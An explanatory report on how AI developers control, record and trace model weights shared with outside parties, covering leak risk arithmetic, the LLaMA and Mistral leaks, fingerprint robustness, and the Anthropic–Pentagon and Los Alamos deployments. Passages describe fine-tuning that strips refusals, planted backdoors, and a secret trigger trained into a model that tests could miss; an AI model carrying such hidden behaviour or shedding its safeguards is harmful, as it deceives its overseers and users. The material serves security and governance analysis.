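# Release and Distribution Controls for Model Weights Shared with Outside Parties

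## What sharing model weights means and what a distribution record contains

The developer of an AI model can let other people use it by running it on machines the developer controls and answering requests over a network, or by giving them the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A distribution record is a document that the developer completes before sharing weights. It states what is being shared, with whom, on what terms, which threats the developer is guarding against, and who approved the decision. The name is descriptive, and no published standard appears to use it.

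During training, a program runs the model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights in each layer of the model, and converts the result into the next fragment of text. It repeats this for each fragment of the answer. None of these steps requires the developer's involvement, so a recipient who has the file, a program that can read it and enough hardware has a working model.

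The hardware to run a large model is expensive, but it costs much less than training one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) works out the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At the original two bytes per weight, it fills 810 gigabytes and needs eleven chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. An 8-billion-weight offshoot of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is small enough to run on a personal computer.

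### What stays behind with the developer

Most of the protection around a commercial chatbot is outside the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses these service-level safeguards on every copy that someone downloads.

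Some protection remains after the weights are shared, because training built it into them. A model that has learned to refuse requests for weapon designs will still refuse them on a stranger's computer, at least at first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a few steps of fine-tuning, a round of further training that costs far less than the original, can often remove refusals. It also cites work on "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Researchers defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

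Keeping dangerous material out of the training data lasts better than adding defences later. Bengio and colleagues describe it as up to ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning, though it may also remove useful abilities from the model. Tse and colleagues point out that a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Developers can also ship a separate filter program with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can switch it off, so it mainly helps against accidents and unskilled misuse.

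Possession also helps an attacker study the model, because someone with the weights can run as many queries as they like and inspect its internals. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on when a trained model counts as anonymous under European data-protection guidance, contrasts this with a hosted service, where the operator limits the number of queries and what they return.

Recipients often don't want the developer to see how they use the model, though. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient data to anyone else to use it. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a hosted model can change without notice.

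### The ways of sharing, in order of control kept

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks any access decision into which group gets access, which part of the model it gets, and what it may do with that part. Weights can reach outside parties under several combinations of these.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the developer keeps |
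|---|---|---|
| Hosting by a cloud partner | A cloud company, whose customers see only an interface | Filters, logs, bans and updates, so far as the partner applies them |
| Copy inside a customer's closed network | One named customer, sometimes on an air-gapped system (one with no outside connection) | A contract and a known location |
| Early access for partners | A few vetted organisations, before any wider release | Contracts, a short list of holders, and the choice to go no further |
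| Gated access | Every applicant whom the developer approves | A list of names and their agreement to the terms |
| Public download | Anyone | A licence, and requests to the sites that carry the file |

The order reflects how much control the developer keeps over where the file spreads. The developer loses control over how the model is used much earlier in that order. For example, a customer with an air-gapped network may guard the file very well, but the developer cannot see prompts or push fixes. Gated access is closer to public download than its name suggests, because one approved applicant can make the file available to everyone by posting it elsewhere.

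A developer can give outside parties early access to a model without sharing its weights. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and the company published the weights only at the end of the release process.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights do not release the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

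### Why publication cannot be undone

Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for public download, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies. A platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a file down, which makes it significantly harder for casual users to get. But anyone who kept a copy can still use it or upload it elsewhere. The publisher of an open model also can't fix a flaw for every user at once, as the host of a closed model can. It can only offer a new version and hope that people install it.

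This was already the standard view in 2024, when NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, reported on open weights. NTIA added the qualification that how well legal tools such as takedown requests work depends partly on a model's size, because people who run very large models tend to rely on commercial data centres. The hardware figures for Llama 3.1 405B support this, but the qualification applies less when someone shrinks the model to fit a smaller machine.

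Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer that waits can still choose whether to release them. Developers vary widely in how long they wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately and released the weights eleven days later. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out the day the models were announced. Eleven days is not long for studying a model's social effects. NTIA quoted an estimate that substantial research on them takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

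Publishing weights lets outsiders check a developer's claims, adapt a model to neglected languages and do safety research that isn't possible through a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

### What recipients can make from the weights

A derivative is a model that someone makes from the shared weights. The common kinds are these:

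- A fine-tune is the model after further training on new data.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when someone loads the two together.
- A quantised copy stores the same weights as less precise numbers, so that the model needs less memory.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- A distilled model is a new, usually smaller model that learns by imitating the outputs of the original.

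Fine-tuning, quantising and merging all take far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. Unlike these, distillation works from a model's outputs, so a customer of a hosted service could attempt it without having the weights file.

### The fields of a distribution record

The first item in the record is the *identity of the artefact*, meaning exactly which files are being shared. A hash identifies them better than a product name, since one model may exist at several precisions and stages of training. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the string. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, describes a signing format that lists every file in a bundle by its hash, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments). The developer should also note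 which filters, if any, go with the weights. A retrained model is a new release and needs a new record.

The developer names a legal entity, a use and a place under *recipient and purpose*. An auditor can check an entry such as "the radiology department, to summarise scan reports, on the hospital's own servers", but "for research" gives them very little to check. The place matters because "self-hosting" can mean renting machines from a cloud company, as Solaiman and colleagues note, and then a second organisation also holds the file.

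*Permitted derivatives* covers which of the kinds above the recipient may make, and whether it may keep, share or publish them. The developer also needs a default for derivatives not listed, because no list will stay complete for long. Tse and colleagues, for example, count pruning (deleting some of the weights), direct editing and planting hidden backdoors among the things people do to released models.

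The *threat model* is a statement of who might misuse or steal the weights, with what resources, and to what end. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes drawing up such profiles before an open release, since afterwards the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. Tse and colleagues offer a usable scale of four actors:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks;
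- skilled developers with a single powerful machine;
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model;
- well-resourced actors with means comparable to the developer's own.

They stress that these groups combine. If one professional team strips the safeguards and posts the result, ordinary users can get an unsafe model without doing anything difficult. So the developer should judge the weights by the most a capable actor could get out of them, not by how the model behaves when it is shared.

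The main threat to a copy in a closed network is theft or a leak, so the recipient's security matters as much as the developer's. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. But they also doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers, so the lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance.

*Revocability* is the degree to which the developer can end a recipient's ability to use weights it already has. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* treats weights as irrevocable once released, whether the developer published them or shared them with a known partner. A contract that requires deletion gives the developer a claim against the partner but no means of deleting the partner's copy, so it does not justify a "yes" in this entry. The entry should separate what the developer can switch off itself from what it can only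 demand.

The *expected uncontrolled copies* field records an estimate of how many working copies the developer will be unable to locate or disable. The estimate may be close to zero when a careful cloud partner hosts the model. With public download, every copy is uncontrolled, so a number means little. Arrangements between these two are harder to estimate, and there does not seem to be an accepted method for doing so. Fingerprints, which are identifying signals in the weights or outputs, can help trace a copy to its source, but Bengio and colleagues call their resistance to later modification an open problem. The estimate also depends on whether a copy works for the people who have it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that what a small hospital can run depends on memory, chips and the smaller derivatives available, so a rough estimate ought to change when a good quantised version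 appears.

*Incident response* specifies whom the recipient calls after a breach, who contacts the hosting sites, and who warns other holders. It has to be realistic about what can still be done. If a published model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, Tse and colleagues expect the response to fall on the wider ecosystem, because the developer cannot recall the copies. It is still unsettled who is accountable when a stranger modifies an open model to cause harm.

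The last item is the *approver*, or release authority, the person or body entitled to decide that a given recipient may receive given weights for a given purpose. Kembery and colleagues urged companies to publish their criteria for widening, rolling back and refusing access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that such decisions should rest on demonstrated safety and context instead of ideology or precedent. The approver's signature is more informative when the record also shows which criteria and test results the approver had at the time.

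### Model cards, licences and standards

A model card describes a model to its users: its purpose, training data, test results and safety features. The card is usually the same for everyone. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* covers publishing tasks such as uploading the weights, writing the card and adding metadata. A licence sets the terms that bind the recipient. NTIA noted in 2024 that licences can be hard to enforce, and Tse and colleagues add that their restrictions do not reliably survive when people upload derivatives. A distribution record may attach both documents, but it concerns one decision about one recipient (or about the public). It also includes the developer's own expectations of what will go wrong, and parts of it would be unwise to publish.

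No standard seems to prescribe such a record. The nearest draft is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which sets out voluntary templates for describing datasets and models. The templates are for documents that anyone may read, and they leave out add-on components such as output filters. The EU's AI Act, in the text reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XII*, requires providers to tell downstream companies a model's release date and methods of distribution. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes "release records", but these would track four dates or milestones per model: announcement, hosted access, weight availability, and the point at which particular kinds of user can run it. Tse and colleagues say that standards for open-weight risk management are urgently needed.

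### Release authority and load checks

A load check is a test that a recipient's machine runs when it opens a model file, for example of the file's hash or signature. It can detect whether the file has changed, but not whether the recipient is allowed to have it, which is for the release authority to decide. Suppose a developer approves a hospital to hold a model and quantise it. An engineer leaves the hospital for a start-up and takes the original files. They pass the load check on the start-up's machine because every hash matches and the signature is valid, although nobody approved the start-up. Back at the hospital, a colleague makes the quantised copy that the distribution record permits. That copy fails the load check because its hashes no longer match the signed list.

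## Leaks from approved recipients: LLaMA and Mistral

Two developers have had leaks similar to the invented case of the engineer who takes the hospital's files to a start-up. In both, the weights appear to have reached the public through someone who had received them legitimately or who worked for a customer that had.

### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described a noncommercial licence focused on research. Meta would approve applicants case by case from universities, government, civil society and industry research laboratories. Approved applicants could download the model files to their own machines.

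On 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched. Meta declined to discuss where the leaked files had come from.

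The most detailed account of the route comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped to spread the copies and published a transcript of his interview under the username shawwn. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and Presser publicised it. Meta disabled it within two hours, but gained very little by doing so, because ninety minutes later Presser had put a complete copy on a commercial storage service. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded it from there.

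*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a statement to Vice in which Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta also said it would keep its open research practices. Meanwhile, Meta sent takedown requests, including a notice dated 20 March that asked GitHub to remove Presser's download project (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, including copies of the project.

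The leak left people who followed the rules worse off than those who didn't. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Stanford researchers, who had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca, were withholding its weights while they talked to Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

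Before that, in June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak three months earlier. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whom it had consulted about the decision, what it had done to prevent a leak, and how it was tracking the copies. They also argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely. A distribution record would have contained most of the answers before the first download.

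### Mistral, 2024

In January 2024 a model named Miqu-1-70B appeared online, and The Decoder reported that an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral, a French developer, of leaking it deliberately, while others suspected an employee or a customer.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", who had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

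Mensch did not name the customer or describe the terms of its contract. He also did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the employee, so the case is weak evidence that watermarks catch leakers. He did say that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that the controls on it were light.

His post did not ask anyone to delete the files, and people were already running them. Mistral may have regarded the leaked model as old, but it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most of the early community tests that The Decoder described. In one test, only GPT-4 did better.

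### Estimating the chance of a leak

Suppose a developer gives weights to *n* recipients, and each has the same probability *p* of leaking them during the period that the estimate covers. One recipient keeps the weights private with probability 1 − *p*. If the recipients' risks are independent, all of them keep the weights private with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is:

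1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak among 12 recipients is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. With 200 recipients it is about 98%. A leak becomes more likely than not at 35 recipients.

The 2% is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. The two leaks can't supply a real rate, because neither Meta's announcement nor Mensch's post gave the exact number of recipients. A developer can at least see how much the answer depends on the assumption:

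| Assumed chance that one recipient leaks | At least one leak among 12 | At least one leak among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 63% |
| 2% | 22% | 98% |
| 5% | 46% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of a leak among 200 recipients below 10%, the developer would need each recipient's chance of leaking to be about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. Better vetting is unlikely to achieve that, so a developer that wants a low risk probably has to shorten the list.

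When the recipient is an organisation, *p* has to cover everyone there who can copy the weights. Mistral approved a customer, and one of the customer's employees leaked the model. If 50 employees can copy the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the organisation's *p* is about 5%.

The formula also assumes that recipients' leaks are independent, which they may not be. Suppose all 200 recipients keep their copies with the same cloud company, and the only way the weights can leak is a break-in there, which has a 2% chance. Each recipient's risk is still 2%, but the chance of at least one leak is 2% instead of 98%. If the break-in happens, though, the intruder gets all 200 copies. Recipients can share other weaknesses too, such as a flaw in the software they use to store the file or a mistake in the developer's vetting.

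Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect on the estimate. If a developer thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%, the average is still 2%, but the chance of a leak among 200 recipients is about 66%, compared with 98% if *p* is known to be 2%.

The number of leaks is a poor guide to the number of copies. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking (*p* = 2%), the expected number of leaking recipients is 0.24 out of 12, or 4 out of 200. But a single leak allows unlimited copying. In LLaMA's case, one torrent and one download link led to Presser's mirror and whatever people copied from it. In the entry for expected uncontrolled copies, the developer should give the chance of a leak and the assumptions behind it, and treat the number of copies after a leak as unlimited.

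### How a separate fingerprint identifies a leaker

The simplest way to trace a leak is to give every recipient a different download link. Presser thought that Meta had done this and could find the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its list. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier code in the leaked model, which may be the same link. Meta did not confirm either account. If the leaked weights matched the official ones exactly, as Di Ferrante's comparison suggests, they contained nothing specific to the leaker, who could have avoided being traced by leaving out the link.

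A fingerprint in the weights is harder to leave out. One put there on purpose is called a watermark. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to add one. The developer can teach the model an unusual behaviour or add a faint pattern to the weights themselves. With a third kind of watermark, the program that runs the model adds the mark as it generates text, so a recipient can turn it off.

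With the first method, the process goes like this:

1. The developer writes a secret set of unusual prompts and answers for each recipient.
2. It trains a separate copy of the model to give those answers to those prompts, and checks that the copy otherwise behaves normally.
3. It sends each copy to its recipient. In that recipient's distribution record it enters the copy's hash, which is now different from everyone else's, and a reference to the secret set.
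4. When a suspect model turns up, the developer tries every recipient's prompts on it. This works even if the suspect is running as someone else's online service and the developer can't get the file.
5. The developer counts the matches for each recipient. It also tries the prompts on unrelated models, to find out how often a match happens by chance.
6. If one recipient's set matches far more often than chance and the others don't, the suspect probably descends from that recipient's copy.

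The fifth step matters more as the number of recipients grows. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving any one of the secret answers. If the matches are independent, its chance of matching all three prompts in a set is one in a million. A developer with 200 recipients tests 200 sets, so the chance that at least one matches by accident is about one in 5,000. Adding a few prompts to each set would make an accidental match much less likely.

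The largest LLaMA model fills about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 200 individually fingerprinted copies would fill 26 terabytes unless the developer made each one on demand. Individual fingerprints also don't help with a public download, where everyone gets the same file.

### Whether fingerprints survive changes to the model

A leaker may alter the file before posting it, or others may alter it afterwards. The Mistral model was already quantised when it appeared. A fingerprint is therefore useful only if it survives common modifications, and the evidence that fingerprints do is mixed.

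Fine-tuning has historically been the main test of fingerprints, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field. *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on three public datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. This completely erased one earlier kind of fingerprint, Chain&Hash, and made another, IF-SFT, unreliable, while the paper's own design did better. *DNF* (2026) fine-tuned on up to 5,000 examples from each of two datasets. The HashChain scheme fell to 0%, meaning none of its secret prompts still produced the right answer, but the IF scheme stayed at 100%. IF and IF-SFT appear to be versions of the same method, so its survival seems to depend on the model and the training as well as the design. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

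The results for quantisation are better, at least for newer designs. The fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* remained effective in quantised models. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that its watermark survived both quantisation methods tested. An earlier scheme did not, even with slightly more test queries.

Merging dilutes a fingerprint because the marked model contributes only part of the result. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) put 1,024 fingerprints into a Llama model with 8 billion weights and merged it with an unmarked relative. More than 60% survived when the marked model made up at least half of the mixture. It did not test smaller shares, on the grounds that they would make the merged model less useful. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) runs a harder test, using shares from 10% to 90%. In *DNF*, HashChain had largely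 disappeared once the marked model's share fell to 50% or 60%, depending on the merging method. *KinGuard* reports nearly 100% survival for its own design at every share tested, and *EverTracer* (2025) also claims to resist merging better than earlier methods.

A 60% survival rate is still useful because the developer doesn't need every prompt to work. If ten prompts each had an independent 60% chance of surviving, all ten would disappear about once in 10,000 times. Their chances are unlikely to be independent, however, since HashChain's fall to 0% shows that one round of fine-tuning can remove a whole set.

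Most of these results come from researchers testing their own designs against older ones, often on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Casper and colleagues warn that common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable, and that there is no standard test for several changes in a row, such as fine-tuning followed by quantisation. A developer that plans to rely on a fingerprint should therefore try the modifications it permits on a marked copy, singly and in combination, and check that the fingerprint survives before sending anything out. Casper and colleagues found no mention of methods for tracing a model's origin in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, though they caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

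### Tracing a copy and recovering it

A fingerprint can show which recipient a leaked copy came from, but it doesn't let the developer recover the copy, which would require making every holder delete the file or stopping the file from working. Meta probably had the means to identify the LLaMA leaker within days, and Mensch publicly attributed the Mistral leak to a customer's employee, but people could keep using both models. Encryption that ties a file to particular hardware, by contrast, is meant to stop a stolen copy from running at all.

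Tracing a leak to a recipient still lets the developer refuse that recipient its next model, make a claim under the contract, or ask the recipient to close whatever gap let the file out. Recipients who know that their copies are marked may also guard them better. But the developer can test only the copies it finds, and it may never find one that someone runs privately on an offline machine.

A match also does not prove who was responsible. It links the leaked model to a particular recipient's copy, but an intruder could have stolen that copy, or one employee could have taken it without anyone else knowing. To find out, the developer needs the recipient's logs of who opened and copied the file, and the recipient will have those only if it agreed to keep them when it received the weights.

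## Weights on classified government networks: Claude and OpenAI o3

Meta and Mistral could not recall their models because copies had reached the public. A developer may be equally unable to recall a copy held only by an approved customer if the customer runs it on a network the developer cannot reach. In 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, argued in two courts over how much control Anthropic kept over Claude on military systems. OpenAI's o3 was running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, by August 2025, but much less is public about that arrangement.

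### How Claude reached the Pentagon

The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies heavily on sworn declarations by Anthropic's staff. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A new model passes through several hands:

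1. Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud companies and the department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
3. The department decides whether to approve the model for use.
4. Military users and contractors send it prompts, which Anthropic cannot see.

The customer also vetted the developer. The department spent 18 months checking Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance.

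Few of the service-level safeguards remain after this handover. The commercial version of Claude runs alongside software that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic can limit use only through the model's training and a usage policy that the platform partners agree to.

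### The usage terms in dispute

By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

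In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another of the department's platforms. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The US government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the department move to another supplier and to keep Claude available during the move.

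On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. A week later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

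### Whether Anthropic could disable or alter a running model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the government's technical case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the department had violated one of the company's restrictions. He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

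Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded in sworn declarations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he stated that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also cannot send out a small correction, as a software company might. It has to train a complete replacement, which then goes through the same testing and approval. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) reports that, in a March declaration, Ramasamy denied that there was a remote kill switch and said that Anthropic's staff could not log in to the department's systems to modify a model. Any update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, apparently Amazon Web Services.

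This evidence came from a party to the case, and no outside engineer seems to have confirmed it in public. But the department did not contradict it, despite having strong reason to. Michael mentioned an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, and the government never claimed that the audit had found anything. By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation.

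They argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, replied that the department tests each model and decides when to deploy it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Her answer was enough to decide the legal point, but it does not show that the tests would catch a hidden behaviour. A saboteur could train a secret trigger into a model the same way a developer trains in a fingerprint, and tests built around ordinary military tasks could easily miss it.

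Michael also complained about an "approval role". He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Even on Michael's account, the company could only have refused permission. It could not have stopped the department from going ahead unless the model itself refused the task.

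### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the department's actions in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute, section 3252. That statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In her view, it was aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

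The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. In April it refused to suspend the measures while it considered them, and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second statute, section 4713, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product, and the majority held that this did not require bad intent. Anthropic had trained Claude in a way that prevented it from performing certain tasks, which the majority counted as manipulation. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen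 Henderson dissented.

The two decisions are compatible on the technical facts. Lin focused mainly on the period after delivery, when Anthropic could do nothing to a model, while the D.C. Circuit majority focused on training, when Anthropic has complete control. Restrictions trained into a model stay in its weights, so a developer can limit what a customer does with the model without logging in to the customer's system. However, Lin treated the two disputed prohibitions as contractual, whereas the majority stressed limits inside the model. It is unclear from the public accounts how often Claude Gov would refuse a prohibited task.

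For now, Lin's judgment blocks the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

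### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's latest "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer. Venado would then move to a classified network, where researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy the model together.

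By 28 August 2025, the move was complete and o3 was running on Venado's own Nvidia chips, according to a second announcement from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratory planned to use the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Since o3 ran on Venado, OpenAI must have allowed a working copy of the weights onto government hardware.

Los Alamos did not explain in either announcement how the weights got onto Venado. Someone could have carried them in on a drive, or OpenAI could have sent them over a network before Venado moved. The laboratory also did not say whether the file was encrypted, who could copy it, what uses the contract ruled out, or what would happen to the weights when the partnership ended. The exact version is uncertain too, since NNSA (2025), the government agency that oversees the three laboratories, referred only to "o-series" models in its version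 of the August announcement. The agreement may well cover all of this, but outsiders can't check.

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, though it may link several secure sites. This protects the weights from most remote attackers, so the main threats are people with authorised access and anyone who handles the equipment. Researchers who only send prompts to o3 don't need access to the weights themselves. An estimate of the risk of a leak should therefore depend on how many administrators and technicians can copy the weights, who may be far fewer than the users at the three laboratories.

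The same separation keeps out the developer, who can't send a remote shutdown command without a connection. A model that had to contact its developer every day for permission to run would stop working as soon as the customer isolated it. Even a list of withdrawn models stored inside the network would go out of date unless someone brought in updates.

### Four powers that revocability can mean

The revocability entry in a distribution record has to separate contractual rights from technical control, and both cases suggest dividing it further, into four powers:

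| Power | Claude on the department's systems | o3 on Venado |
|---|---|---|
| Stop supplying new versions | Yes, unless the government compels supply | Probably, but the terms are not public |
| End the contract | Depends on terms that are not public | Not public |
| Disable a running copy | No, on Anthropic's undisputed evidence | No public evidence of it |
| Prove deletion | No public evidence of it, and Anthropic cannot inspect the systems | No public evidence of it |

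*Stopping new versions* is the most secure of these powers, because only the developer can train the next model. It takes effect slowly, since the customer can keep using the old one, and it has legal limits. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and when he announced the designation he ordered the company to continue its services for up to six months, evidently because the department wanted more than the files it already had.

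*Ending the contract* removes the customer's permission to use the model but leaves it running. In this dispute the customer acted first. Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic. The chain of custody complicates the power to end a contract, because Anthropic may have to act through a contractor or cloud company with its own obligations to the Pentagon.

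Someone other than the developer may be able to disable a copy of the model. A cloud company can ordinarily shut down a program on servers it operates, although on a classified system it might need the government's approval. A developer that hosts through a partner should therefore find out whether the partner can shut the model down and who can order the partner to do so.

*Proving deletion* is the hardest part. Staff were ordered to remove Claude within 180 days, but meeting that deadline would not prove to Anthropic that every copy was gone. Copies might remain in backups, on test systems or on contractors' machines. A customer can show that it wiped a particular disk, but it can't easily show that nobody copied the disk first. The developer usually can't inspect a classified system, so it would probably have to accept a signed statement from the customer.

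### Why a recipient may want access that nobody can revoke

Michael's fear was unfounded for the copies of Claude already in use, but it would be reasonable for a model that had a remote off switch. A military unit that relies on such a model for planning could lose it at a critical moment because of a contract dispute, a mistake by the supplier, or an enemy who learned to operate the switch. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made a broader version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier causes when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology."

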